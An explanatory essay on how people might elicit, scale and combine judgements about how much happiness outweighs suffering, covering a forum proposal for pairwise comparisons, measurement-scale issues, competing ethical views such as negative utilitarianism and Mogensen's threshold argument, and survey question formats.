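# Weighing suffering against happiness by pairwise comparison: eliciting, scaling and combining moral judgements

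## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Weighing suffering against happiness means deciding how much happiness, if any, makes up for a given amount of suffering. The question arises whenever someone with limited resources must choose between helping people who are badly off and making people who are already doing well happier.

Suppose a charitable fund has money for one project. It can treat ten people who live with severe pain, or put on a summer of free concerts for a thousand people who are already in decent spirits and would love them. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the board agrees on all the facts, including that the treatment would remove 200 units of suffering and the concerts would add 500 units of happiness. The board members can still disagree about which project to fund. A member who thinks one unit of happiness cancels one unit of suffering votes for the concerts, since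 500 is more than 200. A member who thinks it takes three units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering considers the treatment worth 600 units of happiness and votes for that. The two projects are equally good at a rate of 2.5, and no further fact about the patients or the audience would settle whether the board should use a higher or lower rate.

Charities already use numbers of roughly this kind. *Guided moral weights clarification tools*, made for donors by the charity evaluator SoGive, gives benchmarks of £5,000 to save a life, £50 to double someone's spending for a year, £200 to avert a year of severe depression and £5 to avert the suffering of one chicken in very poor conditions. By these benchmarks, averting a year of severe depression is worth as much as doubling four people's spending for a year or averting the suffering of forty such chickens. SoGive accepts that donors may weigh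 these outcomes differently and offers the tools so that they can work out their own rates.

One proposal is to work out such rates from people's choices in pairwise comparisons. A great many people would answer simple questions about which of two cases is better, worse or more important.

### The forum proposal

A contributor who writes as Beyond Singularity posted the proposal, *Why Moral Weights Have Two Types and How to Measure Them*, on the Effective Altruism Forum on 17 July 2025. The forum is a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. Beyond Singularity imagines designing a system that must choose between preventing the suffering of a crow, a cow, a human or a digital mind. The designer would need to know how much each being counts (*w*) and how good or bad its experiences are (*v*).

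A month earlier, Beyond Singularity (2025), in *Beyond Short-Termism*, had put both into a formula for the total value of an outcome:

*U* = Σ δᵗ · *w*ᵢ · *v*ᵢ(*t*)

The sum runs over every being *i* and every moment *t*, and δ sets how much later moments count compared with the present. The author illustrates this with a society deciding whether to build a hydroelectric dam. The recommendation is to build if δ is 0.9 and distant others have a weight of 0.2, but not to build if δ is 1.02 and the weights are 1.4 for future people and 1.3 for animals. These verdicts are only illustrations, because the author supplies no values of *v* for the dam. In that post, *v* is a list of "channels", including suffering, rather than a single number, and the author put off the question of how to weigh one channel against another.

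The July post suggests where *w* and *v* might come from. No instrument measures how bad an experience is, so for *v* the author proposes asking which of two experiences is worse, for example a parrot's week in social isolation or a chicken's week in a tight cage. Given thousands of such answers, a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry, which turns choices between pairs into a score for each item, would place the experiences on one scale.

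The post sets provisional weights for *w* using a ladder of needs and capacities. Its five levels are staying alive (food, water, breath), physical comfort, basic agency such as moving about, social and mental life, and complex agency such as creativity or caring for young. Somebody checks which of these a cow, a crow or a chatbot plausibly has, and then works out its weight from several moral perspectives. One is based mainly on the ability to suffer at the level of physical comfort, another gives more weight to beings with higher mental and social abilities, and another gives every being equal weight once it passes a basic threshold. This produces a range of starting weights for each being. Members of the public then see sample figures (0.3 for a cow and 0.25 for a crow in the post) and adjust them according to their own beliefs and how confident they are, and the shared figures shift over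 time.

This is a forum author's sketch. Beyond Singularity reports no survey or other data and no fitted model, gives no rule for converting a profile of levels into a figure like 0.3, and does not specify how far one person's adjustment should move the shared number. The author acknowledges some of this, describing the ladder as an illustration that draws on no existing academic taxonomy. In another thread the author wrote, "I'm not an expert on moral weights research itself", and recommended that teams with opposed leanings estimate animals' weights separately, using methods fixed in advance, and then compare results. That would also be a good test of the July proposal.

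The post hardly mentions happiness. A reader noticed this and raised the matter of positive versus negative experience in the comments. The reader mentioned the philosopher David Pearce, who by the reader's account confines ethics to reducing negative experience, and then took the milder view that reducing suffering matters more but happiness should still count. Beyond Singularity, the post's author, agreed that positive experiences matter. The author added that since there is no consensus on how to weigh the two, their relative weight should come from feedback, through pairwise comparisons and by aggregating moral intuitions across perspectives.

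That short reply would require much more of the method than the post does. The question about the parrot and the chicken compares two bad weeks. Answers to many such questions could produce a good ranking of suffering without placing any happiness on the scale.

### Ideal and real weights

A person may sincerely believe that farmed animals deserve protection and still buy cheap chicken without thinking about it. Beyond Singularity calls the weight the person believes is right the ideal weight, and the weight their behaviour shows the real weight. The difference between the two is the value–action gap. Beyond Singularity also separates ideal weights from what people say aloud, because people tend to say what makes them look good.

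Survey answers are evidence about the ideal weight, though people partly answer to flatter themselves. What people buy, donate to and vote for is evidence about the real weight, but it is also hard to interpret. Someone who buys cheap chicken may care little about chickens, be short of money, or have no idea how the bird lived. The forum plan treats people's adjustments to the sample figures as evidence about both kinds of weight, but adjusting a number on a screen is much closer to stating a belief than to buying dinner. To learn real weights, a researcher would need records of what the same people do.

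The distinction applies to the trade-off as well as to beings. A member of the fund's board might profess a rate of three to one but have voted for the concerts at every meeting for ten years, which suggests a different rate. Beyond Singularity would record both rates, treating the ideal as the goal and trying to narrow the gap. In a comment, the author compares moral progress to a staircase, because people raise the ideal once their behaviour catches up with it. If that is right, any estimate of the rate will go out of date, and somebody will have to measure it again.

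### Valence, moral weight and exchange rate

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. Moral weight is how much a being's welfare counts, which is separate from how good or bad its experiences are. The exchange rate is how many units of happiness someone thinks it takes to outweigh one unit of suffering.

Valence, moral weight and the exchange rate are easy to confuse, so here is an example with invented numbers. A sum of money can pay a vet to cure a dog's infected tooth, or it can send a woman to a concert. The cure spares the dog an hour of pain at a valence of −6, and the concert lifts the woman from 0 to +8 for an hour. Suppose the woman's moral weight is 1, the dog's is 0.5, and the exchange rate is 2, so suffering counts twice as much as happiness of the same intensity. The cure is then worth 6 × 0.5 × 2 = 6 and the concert 8 × 1 = 8, so the money goes to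 the concert. The following variations change one quantity at a time.

| | Dog's valence | Dog's moral weight | Exchange rate | Value of the cure | Value of the concert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −6 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| The pain is worse than it looked | −9 | 0.5 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Dogs count for more | −6 | 0.75 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Suffering counts for more | −6 | 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 8 |

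Each change raises the value of the cure to 9 and directs the money to the vet, but for a different reason. Better knowledge of dogs' nerves and behaviour might settle how bad the tooth feels, but not how much a dog matters. The exchange rate between suffering and happiness is not specific to dogs, so somebody who moves it from 2 to 3 will also decide differently between two humans. A researcher who sees only that a respondent chose the vet cannot tell which of these reasons the respondent had.

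Moral weight is the easiest of the quantities to eliminate, because a question can put the same being on both sides, as in "Would three hours of this concert make up, for you, for an hour of that toothache?" Valence and exchange rate are much harder to separate, because a pain of −6 at a rate of 2 leads to the same choices as a pain of −12 at a rate of 1. To distinguish them, a researcher needs evidence of how strong the pain feels that does not come from trading pain against pleasure. Without it, the same answers fit both "suffering counts double" and "this pain is twice as intense as we thought".

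Researchers who compare species have had trouble with a related confusion, between capacity for welfare and moral status. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2020) published *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* partly to clear it up. In its author's experience, many conversations supposedly about moral status are really about capacity for welfare. A being's capacity for welfare is the range between the best and the worst that its life can go, and its moral status is the degree to which its welfare matters. Multiplying welfare by status gives what the report calls status-adjusted welfare, much as the forum formula multiplies *v* by *w*. The philosopher Peter Singer denies that moral status comes in degrees, while Shelly Kagan holds that it does, but even someone who agrees with Singer can think that a human's worst hour is far worse than a shrimp's.

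Rethink Priorities later published the best-known figures in the field, a set of "moral weights" for animals that donors and forum writers quote widely, but the label is misleading. Bob Fischer, replying for the project in the discussion under *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?*, wrote that one important criticism of the project is that "it's badly named". Its figures estimate how intense good and bad states can be in different species, and they serve as moral weights only if one accepts several contentious assumptions. The estimates are also very uncertain. In the same discussion, Vasco Grilo pointed out that Fischer's book puts the welfare range of a shrimp at 8% of a human's, whereas the ratio of their neuron counts, which Grilo considers one reasonable basis for a guess, would put it at about one millionth. These figures differ by a factor of 80,000, and neither addresses how much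 shrimps matter or how to weigh suffering against happiness.

### What kind of scale an exchange rate needs

An exchange rate is a ratio, and plenty of perfectly good numbers do not support ratios. The standard vocabulary here comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who in the 1940s sorted scales by what their numbers allow one to conclude. (The simplest type, the nominal scale, only labels things, like the numbers on football shirts.)

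An ordinal scale gives only an order. The usual example is the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, which rests on a scratch test in which the harder mineral scratches the softer. The test does not show whether the step from 3 to 4 is as big as the step from 4 to 5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, other methods do allow ratio scales of hardness, so the limitation comes from the scratch test and not from hardness itself. A single answer to "which is worse?" is like a scratch test because it gives an order but no distances. Information about distances has to come from somewhere else, such as the pattern across many answers.

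On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal differences, but the zero is set by convention. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. Temperatures of 90°F and 45°F have a ratio of two in Fahrenheit, but in Celsius they are 32.2° and 7.2°, a ratio of more than four. *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, an encyclopaedia entry, uses a similar conversion to show that "twice as warm" has no meaning on such scales.

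A ratio scale has equal steps and a zero that means none of the quantity being measured, as with length, a count of objects or temperature in kelvins. According to the textbook *Introductory Statistics*, we can say that a person who scores 30 has twice as much of something as a person who scores 15 only if the scale has this kind of zero.

An exchange rate between suffering and happiness requires a ratio scale, with its zero at the neutral point, the level of experience that is neither good nor bad. Suppose people's choices put an hour of a certain headache at 1 and an hour of a certain concert at 5, and the same people judge that three hours of the concert just make up for one hour of the headache. If the neutral point is at 3, the headache is 2 units of suffering and each hour of the concert is 2 units of happiness. Then 6 units of happiness offset 2 of suffering, and the exchange rate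 is 3, which gives suffering triple weight. If the neutral point is at 4, the headache is 3 units of suffering and each hour of the concert is 1 unit of happiness. Then 3 units offset 3, and the same answers give an exchange rate of 1, which weights suffering and happiness equally.

The units also have to match, because stretching only the part of the scale below zero would change the rate, just as moving the zero would.

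Not all statisticians accept Stevens's types. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using them to design statistical software. They argue that this practice ignores old criticisms and decades of work on data analysis. But the problem with the headache comes from subtraction and does not depend on these labels. It affects the forum proposal because only the differences between scores are meaningful in a Bradley–Terry model, so the zero has to come from other questions.

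### The steps in order

1. Decide which quantity the answers should measure, and which moral positions they must be able to express, including the position that no amount of happiness outweighs the worst suffering.
2. Write pairs of cases that vary that quantity and hold the others still.
3. Collect people's choices and fit a model that gives each case a score.
4. Find the neutral point, and work out the exchange rate from it.
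5. Test whether the answers stay put when the same people answer again or the wording changes.
6. Combine the answers of people who disagree with one another.
7. Combine the verdicts of different moral theories, which may not line up with the opinions of any group of respondents.
8. Pass the result on, with its uncertainty, to those who will use it, for instance to developers who want to teach an AI system values.

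## Positions the answers must be able to express

Suppose a survey asks how many hours of happiness make up for an hour of severe pain, and people answer on a slider that stops at 100. Nine respondents choose 20. The tenth believes no amount of happiness would make up for the pain, and chooses 100 because the slider goes no further. The average is 28. If the slider had stopped at 1,000, the same ten people's average would have been 118. If the researcher throws out the tenth answer as unusable, the average is 20.

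The tenth respondent thinks there is no such number, and none of these averages reflects that. A researcher who accepts only finite rates excludes some moral positions before anyone answers. Philosophers have worked out most of these positions in debates about utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's wellbeing. But anyone who gives wellbeing some weight needs a view on the rate.

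### Equal weight

On the symmetric view, a unit of happiness cancels a unit of suffering. *What Is the Difference Between Weak Negative and Non-Negative Ethical Views?* (Simon Knutsson, 2016) gives the Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö as a clear example of someone who holds this view. Tännsjö also believes that happiness and suffering come in units that we could in principle measure.

The best argument for equal weight starts from the trades people make in their own lives, such as sprinting for the bus to get to the theatre on time or working hard to afford nicer food. Suppose everyone in a town wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, where a unit is a fixed amount of benefit or harm to the person. If each unit of suffering counts three times as much as a unit of happiness (a rate of 3), the suffering counts as 15 against 10, so the trade is morally bad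 even though everybody gains from it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), calls this the worse-for-everyone argument and considers it the main objection to giving suffering extra weight.

Karl Popper rejected the symmetric view, writing that suffering makes "a direct moral appeal", whereas there is no similar call to cheer up a man who is doing well anyway. Ord replies that Popper's example changes two things at once, because the person who suffers is also worse off. To separate them, he suggests a choice between sparing a very fortunate person a minor pain and giving some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who would rather help the wretched person, or who hesitates, probably cares about helping the worse off as well as about relieving suffering.

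The charitable fund's choice between patients in severe pain and concert-goers in decent spirits has the same flaw. A vote for the patients could come from a high rate or from a wish to help the worst off first. It could even come from a symmetric view, if the voter assumes that money usually buys more relief than joy. Ord thinks nearly all classical utilitarians would accept that assumption in many common cases.

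### More weight for suffering

Negative-leaning views have a finite rate above 1. Jamie Mayerfeld, who wrote a book on suffering and moral responsibility, believes that "suffering is more bad than happiness is good", and that we can compare the two on one scale.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) supports this kind of view with a thought experiment. A thousand Buddhist monks are meditating, perfectly contented, in a temple that will collapse in ten minutes and kill them all. Nobody can save them, but someone could release a harmless gas that would make them euphoric until the end. Releasing the gas seems kind but not very important, whereas turning a thousand people's mild suffering into agony would obviously be terrible. The organisation concedes that the case looks different if the monks start out euphoric and somebody takes that away, but it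 thinks they would still be fine.

The worse-for-everyone argument is the strongest objection here. In a reply to Ord, Knutsson (2016) first disputes the everyday examples of trading suffering for happiness. Exercise prevents bad sleep and ill health, and somebody who leaves a film early may feel frustrated all evening, so many of these trades exchange suffering for less suffering. He then offers a clearer case, in which someone agrees to let a medical company make them ill for a while and spends the fee on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. Knutsson finds it reasonable if a negative-leaning view implies that this is unwise.

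His more general reply is that suffering may be worse *for the person* than happiness of the same size is good for them. If so, the townspeople's trade of 5 for 10 leaves them worse off, and morality does not conflict with their interests. The drawback is that people who gladly accept such trades are then sometimes wrong about what is good for them, but many theories of wellbeing imply that people can be wrong about this.

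A survey can distinguish these two versions of the view. A respondent who thinks suffering is worse for the person might give a rate of 3 both for their own life and for trades between strangers. A respondent who thinks the extra weight is purely moral might give 1 for their own life and 3 for strangers.

People can also judge the two kinds of trade differently for other reasons. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes someone at the beach who crosses hot sand barefoot to swim and thinks the swim is worth the pain. It then asks us to imagine producing the painful sand-moments and pleasant swimming-moments as separate experiences, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. It is much less obvious in this case that the swimming makes the sand worthwhile. Cravings, a taste for adventure and life plans can all make a trade attractive to the person making it, but none of them applies to disconnected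 experiences.

### Only suffering counts

Strict negative utilitarians give happiness no weight of its own. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, whom Knutsson cites, argues that "only pain matters morally" and that pleasure matters only because going without it can hurt.

The best case for this comes from an idea, common in Buddhism and Epicureanism, that we want pleasure mainly because it relieves craving, boredom and discomfort. A mind without these would lack nothing, so more pleasure would solve no problem for it. The Center on Long-Term Risk presents this idea sympathetically but leaves open whether our longer-term goals matter too.

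Ord objects to strict negative utilitarianism by imagining a utopia full of love and excitement, with no suffering, that is about to lose almost all its joy and be reduced to muzak and potatoes, an example he borrows from Derek Parfit. Someone who holds this view has no reason to prevent the loss. The Buddhist or Epicurean reply is that the loss looks tragic only from outside, to people who have plans for how their lives should go. If the people left with muzak and potatoes never want anything to change, their world is perfect as they experience it. But few people would accept that nothing of value had been lost.

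R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that anyone who only wants to minimise suffering should want to destroy the world. Knutsson answers that symmetric utilitarians face a similar problem, since they seem unable to object to painlessly killing everyone and replacing them with equally happy people. If he is right, both views have a similar problem, so his answer gives no reason to prefer minimising suffering alone.

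Some people avoid the muzak objection by letting happiness break ties, while still holding that no amount of happiness outweighs any suffering. Ord responds with the example of a person in the utopia who pricks a thumb on a thorn while smelling a rose, and who thinks the smell was well worth it. This view implies that we should sacrifice nearly all the joy in that world to prevent the prick.

### Suffering beyond a threshold

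Most people who hold a lexical view think happiness can outweigh suffering below some threshold but not above it. Ord reads David Pearce this way, although the commenter on the forum proposal took Pearce to care only about negative experience. According to Knutsson, the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius also thought some evils were so bad that he could not see how any amount of good could counterbalance them. Magnus Vinding defends a related view in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, which gives priority to those who are or will be in extreme suffering.

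The Center on Long-Term Risk argues for a threshold by describing a choice between dying painlessly now and undergoing the worst possible torture for a week, followed by forty years of bliss. People who refuse the torture seem to think that, for them, no happiness on offer makes up for it. But a refusal shows only that forty years is not enough, so a survey should also include longer periods.

Other people would accept the deal, but their acceptance is also hard to interpret. In *Tradeoffs between good and bad parts of lives*, a list of research questions, the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a person might judge one way at home in front of a computer and another way under torture. During the week of torture they would almost certainly want to cancel the deal, but some years into the bliss they might be glad they hadn't cancelled it.

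Ord objects that thresholds require a strange jump. His argument uses a long line of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely many times as bad as the one below it, agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. With 200 steps, each 10% worse than the last, agony is about 190 million times as bad. Happiness can outweigh a pinprick, so enough happiness should outweigh agony. To resist this, a believer in thresholds has to accept a jump somewhere along the line (or in the number of pinpricks), or a limit on the total value of happiness.

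Knutsson replies that the jump need not be sharp. No single hair separates a bald man from one who is not bald, yet some men are bald. This explains why nobody can point to the exact pain where the threshold lies, but it does not fully explain how small steps lead from pains that happiness can outweigh to pains that it cannot. Philosophers still disagree about that.

He also considers a limit on the total value of happiness. If that value can never exceed 1 million units, however much happiness there is, happiness can outweigh suffering of 500,000 units but not suffering of 2 million. This differs from a threshold of intensity because enough mild pains could together exceed the limit too.

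The table shows how much happiness someone with each view would demand in return for different amounts of suffering, and what they would prefer if neither option contained any suffering. It assumes that toothaches add up.

| View | One hour of toothache | A billion hours of toothache | A week of the worst torture | Two options without suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | A finite amount | A finite amount | A finite amount | The happier one |
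| Negative-leaning | More than on the symmetric view | More than on the symmetric view | More than on the symmetric view | The happier one |
| Threshold of intensity | A finite amount | A finite amount | No amount is enough | The happier one |
| Limit on the value of happiness | A finite amount | No amount is enough | No amount is enough, if the torture passes the limit | The happier one, by a shrinking margin |
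| Lexical for all suffering | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | The happier one |
| Strict negative utilitarian | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | Indifferent |

A survey with questions only about toothaches and torture would not distinguish strict negative utilitarians from people who count happiness only when suffering is equal.

### Mogensen's argument

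People who have never considered a threshold may already hold beliefs that lead to one. In *The weight of suffering*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) derives a threshold from two judgements that many people find plausible. He compares populations of whole lives, not single experiences, and assumes a zero level above which a life is worth living.

The argument needs three structural principles:

- **Completeness:** of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
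- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Separability:** adding the same people to both populations never changes which is better.

One of the two judgements denies the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which says that ten billion lives of unrelieved agony are better than some vast number of lives that are *almost* worth living. (It mirrors Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, on which a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives.) Most people find the reverse conclusion very hard to believe, so Mogensen takes as a premise that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of "barely bad" lives, which fall just short of being worth living.

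The other premise is that whatever good lives we add to the world, adding enough bad lives along with them makes the world worse overall, even if each bad life is only barely bad.

Suppose that one tortured life were at least as good as 1,000 barely bad lives. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be at least as good as 2,000 barely bad ones, three at least as good as 3,000, and so on, up to ten billion at least as good as ten trillion. This contradicts the premise about torture. The same argument works for any number in place of 1,000, so by completeness, a single tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives.

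Take a world *X* and add any group *Y* of good lives, however many and however blissful. By the premise about adding lives, there is some number *n* of barely bad lives that would make the combined addition a change for the worse. Replacing those *n* lives with one tortured life makes things worse still. Writing ≻ for "is better than":

*X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *n* barely bad lives ≻ *X* + *Y* + one tortured life

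So no number of good lives can make up for adding even one tortured life.

Mogensen does not ask us to accept this. The most serious problem with accepting it is that human extinction, or the extinction of all sentient life, would seem to be for the best, since the future will almost certainly contain some tortured lives. A defender could set the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever fall below it. The conclusion also concerns only which outcomes are better, so we may still have other moral reasons to preserve humanity.

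Some people find the conclusion plausible anyway because of Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a whole city's happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Vinding, in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, uses the story to question whether good lives can outweigh miserable ones. Mogensen thinks we react to the wrong the city does to the child. He does not have the same reaction when he imagines the child in a far-off country, with the city's happiness no longer dependent on her misery. A survey question in which people cause or exploit the suffering may therefore measure attitudes to wrongdoing rather than the rate.

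Someone who rejects the conclusion has to give up one of the assumptions behind it. Mogensen cannot take giving up transitivity seriously. Giving up separability means the value of creating new people could depend on lives in ancient Egypt, which no one can affect. He finds it more plausible to give up completeness and say that we cannot rank some populations. But this helps little, because the other assumptions still imply that no number of good lives makes up for some fixed number of tortured ones. Even if that fixed number is ten billion, it is tiny compared with one estimate of the expected number of future people, 10²⁸.

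Rejecting the premise about torture most naturally means accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Some philosophers do not mind this, and symmetric utilitarians already face it. One can also say that the tortured population is never better but not always worse. But if the other premise holds and the future contains enough tortured lives, it then follows that instantly destroying all sentient life would not be worse than that future, however many blissful lives it also contained.

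Rejecting the premise about adding lives means accepting that some lives are so good that they justify adding any number of barely bad ones. Lexical total utilitarianism implies this because it gives each life a pair of numbers, the first for what is deep and important in it and the second for what is trivial, and the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. If a very good life is (1, 0) and a barely bad life is (0, −1), then one very good life and *n* barely bad lives add up to (1, −*n*), which is better than (0, 0) however large *n* is. If a tortured life is (−3, 0), four very good lives outweigh it.

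Someone with this view thinks that some finite number of very good lives would make up for a tortured one, but that no number of barely bad lives would outweigh a very good one. A survey should therefore allow "no amount" as an answer both when it asks how much happiness would make up for some suffering and when it asks how much mild suffering would outweigh some happiness. If most animal lives are barely bad, whether the world is good overall could depend on whether enough of them can outweigh the best human lives, because there are so many animals. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants and 20 billion chickens alive at any time.

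### Whether happiness and suffering share a unit

A finite rate such as 3 also needs units, and Ord argues that there are no suitable ones for negative-leaning views. If a unit is a fixed amount of moral value, one unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness by definition, so the rate is always 1. If a unit is a fixed contribution to a person's wellbeing, the negative-leaning view is open to the worse-for-everyone argument. He sees no other way to put suffering and happiness on one scale.

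Knutsson replies that this is also a problem for the symmetric view, because "equal weight" needs a common unit as much as "double weight" does. He agrees with an objection that the philosopher Thomas Hurka describes, that calling a pain more intense than a pleasure may only mean that the pain is more bad than the pleasure is good. If so, there is no separate fact about intensity for a moral weight to multiply.

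Suppose one person thinks that a scientist's joy at making the discovery of her life is as great as the misery of someone with severe depression. Another thinks that only a far greater happiness would match that misery, perhaps one that no human has ever felt. Both could agree that equal amounts cancel out and disagree only about which amounts are equal, so the second person need not be negative-leaning, even if they sound it. If there is no separate fact about intensity, no evidence could decide between "suffering counts double" and "that suffering is twice as great as you think", because they would mean the same thing.

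Some writers think happiness and suffering can be compared on a common scale. Tännsjö, following an idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth, counts just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect in how good or bad an experience feels. Mayerfeld thinks we can judge by intuition which suffering is about as great as a given happiness. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a contributor called Benthamite suggests defining a unit of happiness by the happiest brain that could be made from a fixed number of particles, and a matching unit of suffering by the brain that would suffer most, made from the same number. These units do not depend on how anyone would trade happiness against suffering. But the proposal does not show that the two brains would feel equally strongly, so a sceptic could still say that one unit is larger.

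People can also use numbers without believing that happiness and suffering have objective units. Knutsson describes Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, as assigning numbers to happiness and suffering *as if* they were measurable in such units. David Althaus, in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, says that he shares Tomasik's approach and that there are probably no objective units. Such a person's rate summarises their judgements about particular cases, and we can understand it only if we know which cases they had in mind.

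Units are less of a problem for the lexical view. As Knutsson notes, someone could point to a case of suffering and say that no happiness makes up for it, without measuring either. Similarly, someone can think that no amount of heat makes up for some suffering without putting the two on one scale.

### Intensity and moral weight

People who say that suffering is worse than happiness is good may mean that the worst pains are more intense than the greatest pleasures, or that suffering counts more than equally intense happiness. In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, Tomasik (2015) holds both views. He thinks that severe pains in evolved animals tend to be more intense than severe pleasures. Even if some minds could feel pleasures as intense as the worst pains, he thinks preventing suffering would still have an urgency that creating happiness lacks.

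Someone can accept the claim about strength without the claim about weight. The philosopher Travis Timmerman explains in a forum comment that equal amounts of suffering and happiness could count equally even if some beings can feel much more bad than good at any one moment. He thinks equal weight should be the default, because giving suffering extra weight looks arbitrary without an argument for it.

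One evolutionary reason to expect pains to be stronger than pleasures is that a fatal injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while one more mating adds only a few. Critics of suffering-focused ethics use this to argue that evolution has skewed our intuitions, so we should not trust them. Vinding tries to answer them in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. But if evolution made our pains stronger, people who require a lot of happiness to outweigh pain may be judging the pain accurately. The critics' argument undermines these people's answers only if evolution also made them exaggerate how bad pain is.

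Researchers could use just noticeable differences as the independent measure they need to tell strength from weight. Suppose respondents want six hours of a concert in return for one hour of a headache, and careful tests put the concert 20 just noticeable steps above neutral and the headache 40 steps below. Multiplying steps by hours, they want 120 step-hours of happiness for 40 of suffering, a rate of 3. If the tests had put the headache 120 steps below neutral, the same answers would give a rate of 1, and the strength of the headache would fully explain why respondents want six hours of the concert.

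Even then, somebody could deny that a step of pain is as strong as a step of pleasure, but the disagreement would be about that assumption and at least easier to see. A researcher without such a measure can still report that people want six hours of this concert in exchange for one hour of this headache. That ratio is useful for choosing between the concert and a headache cure, but it does not show how much suffering counts in general. Applying it to an animal whose pleasures might be as strong as its pains would be risky.

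### Different rates for different pairs

Althaus proposes to measure people's rates with questions about whole worlds. Respondents imagine creating a utopia of *X* happy people that also contains 100 people in extreme suffering, and give the smallest *X* for which they would create it. He calls a person's rate their N-ratio, for "normative", and distinguishes it from their E-ratio, which is how much good they *expect* for each unit of bad in the future. Someone with a rate of 100 would think the future worth having if they expected 1,000 units of good for each unit of bad, but not if they expected only 10. Two people with the same rate can therefore disagree about whether the future will be good because they expect different things to happen, so asking them that question would not reveal that their rates are the same.

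But a person may not have a single N-ratio. Althaus imagines Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for just one hour of flourishing. If "many years" means ten, she wants about 5.3 million minutes of flourishing for each minute of torture, but only 1/168 of a minute for each minute of depression. These rates differ by a factor of nearly 900 million. Most people find torture more intense than depression, but even if Anna found it a thousand times as intense, a factor of nearly 900,000 would remain. Someone else might have the opposite pattern, and asking either of them about only one kind of suffering would be misleading.

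To find out how common this is, Althaus suggests asking a few hundred people thirty such questions that vary the kind of suffering, its intensity, how long it lasts and how many people it affects. For each question, the researcher would rank the respondents by how much happiness they demanded. Ranking can accommodate the answer "infinite", which goes at the top. If the people who demand the most on some questions also tend to demand the most on the others, it makes sense to say they have a generally high rate, even though the numbers differ from question to question. If Anna ranks near the top for torture and near the bottom for depression, and many other people are similarly mixed, the researcher should report a separate rate for each pair of experiences.

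## Writing the comparison questions

Most ways of writing these questions come from health economists, who have spent decades asking people how bad it is to be ill. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many very happy months make up for one month of severe back pain. The table shows six ways to ask, with the answers of a respondent who thinks the number is three. It treats a month of dreamless sleep as neither good nor bad, though whether it really is neutral is a separate problem. The respondent's exchange rate is 3 only if the happy and painful months are equally intense.

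| Format | Sample question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pairwise choice | Maria has a painful month and then four happy months. Nadia spends those five months in dreamless sleep. Whose five months were better? | Maria's |
| Best–worst choice | Over seven months, Maria had one painful month and six happy ones. Nadia had one painful month, four happy ones and two asleep. Olga had one painful month, two happy ones and four asleep. Petra slept throughout. Who had the best time, and who had the worst? | Maria the best, Olga the worst |
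| Equivalence question | Maria has a painful month. How many happy months would have to follow for the whole period to be exactly as good as sleeping through it? | 3 |
| Time trade-off | You have a year to live, with one painful month and then eleven happy ones. How many months of life, all of them happy, would be just as good? | 8 |
| Standard gamble | You can sleep through next month, or take a drug that gives you either a happy month or a painful one. What chance of the happy month would make the drug exactly as good as sleeping? | 75% |
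| Person trade-off | One programme lets 100 people sleep through a painful month. Another gives a happy month to people who would otherwise sleep through it. How many people must the second reach to do as much good as the first? | 300 |

### What each format reveals

The pairwise choice is the easiest to answer because it takes no arithmetic and no opinion about risk, but the researcher learns only how the respondent ranks the options. If the respondent picks Maria when Maria gets four happy months, and Nadia when Maria gets two, the number of happy months the respondent would want for Maria lies between two and four. But if no question gives Maria more than ten happy months, a respondent who would want twenty gives the same answers as one who would want a thousand.

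A best–worst choice orders several pairs at once. By naming Maria as best and Olga as worst, the respondent orders five of the six possible pairs, all except Nadia and Petra. She thinks Maria did better than Petra, who slept, and Olga did worse, so her number is between two and six. This assumes that people judge "best" and "worst" by the same standard and read all four descriptions with care. The choice also doesn't show that any of the women had a good time, because the respondent has to name one as best even if all four were miserable.

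An equivalence question gives a rate immediately, provided that the respondent has one and that each additional happy month is worth as much as the first. Althaus admits in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* that many people may make up their number. He still thinks that making up numbers for many cases and reflecting on them is often better than making up the whole decision. This is a reasonable defence for someone working out their own priorities, but a weaker one for averaging quick answers from many strangers.

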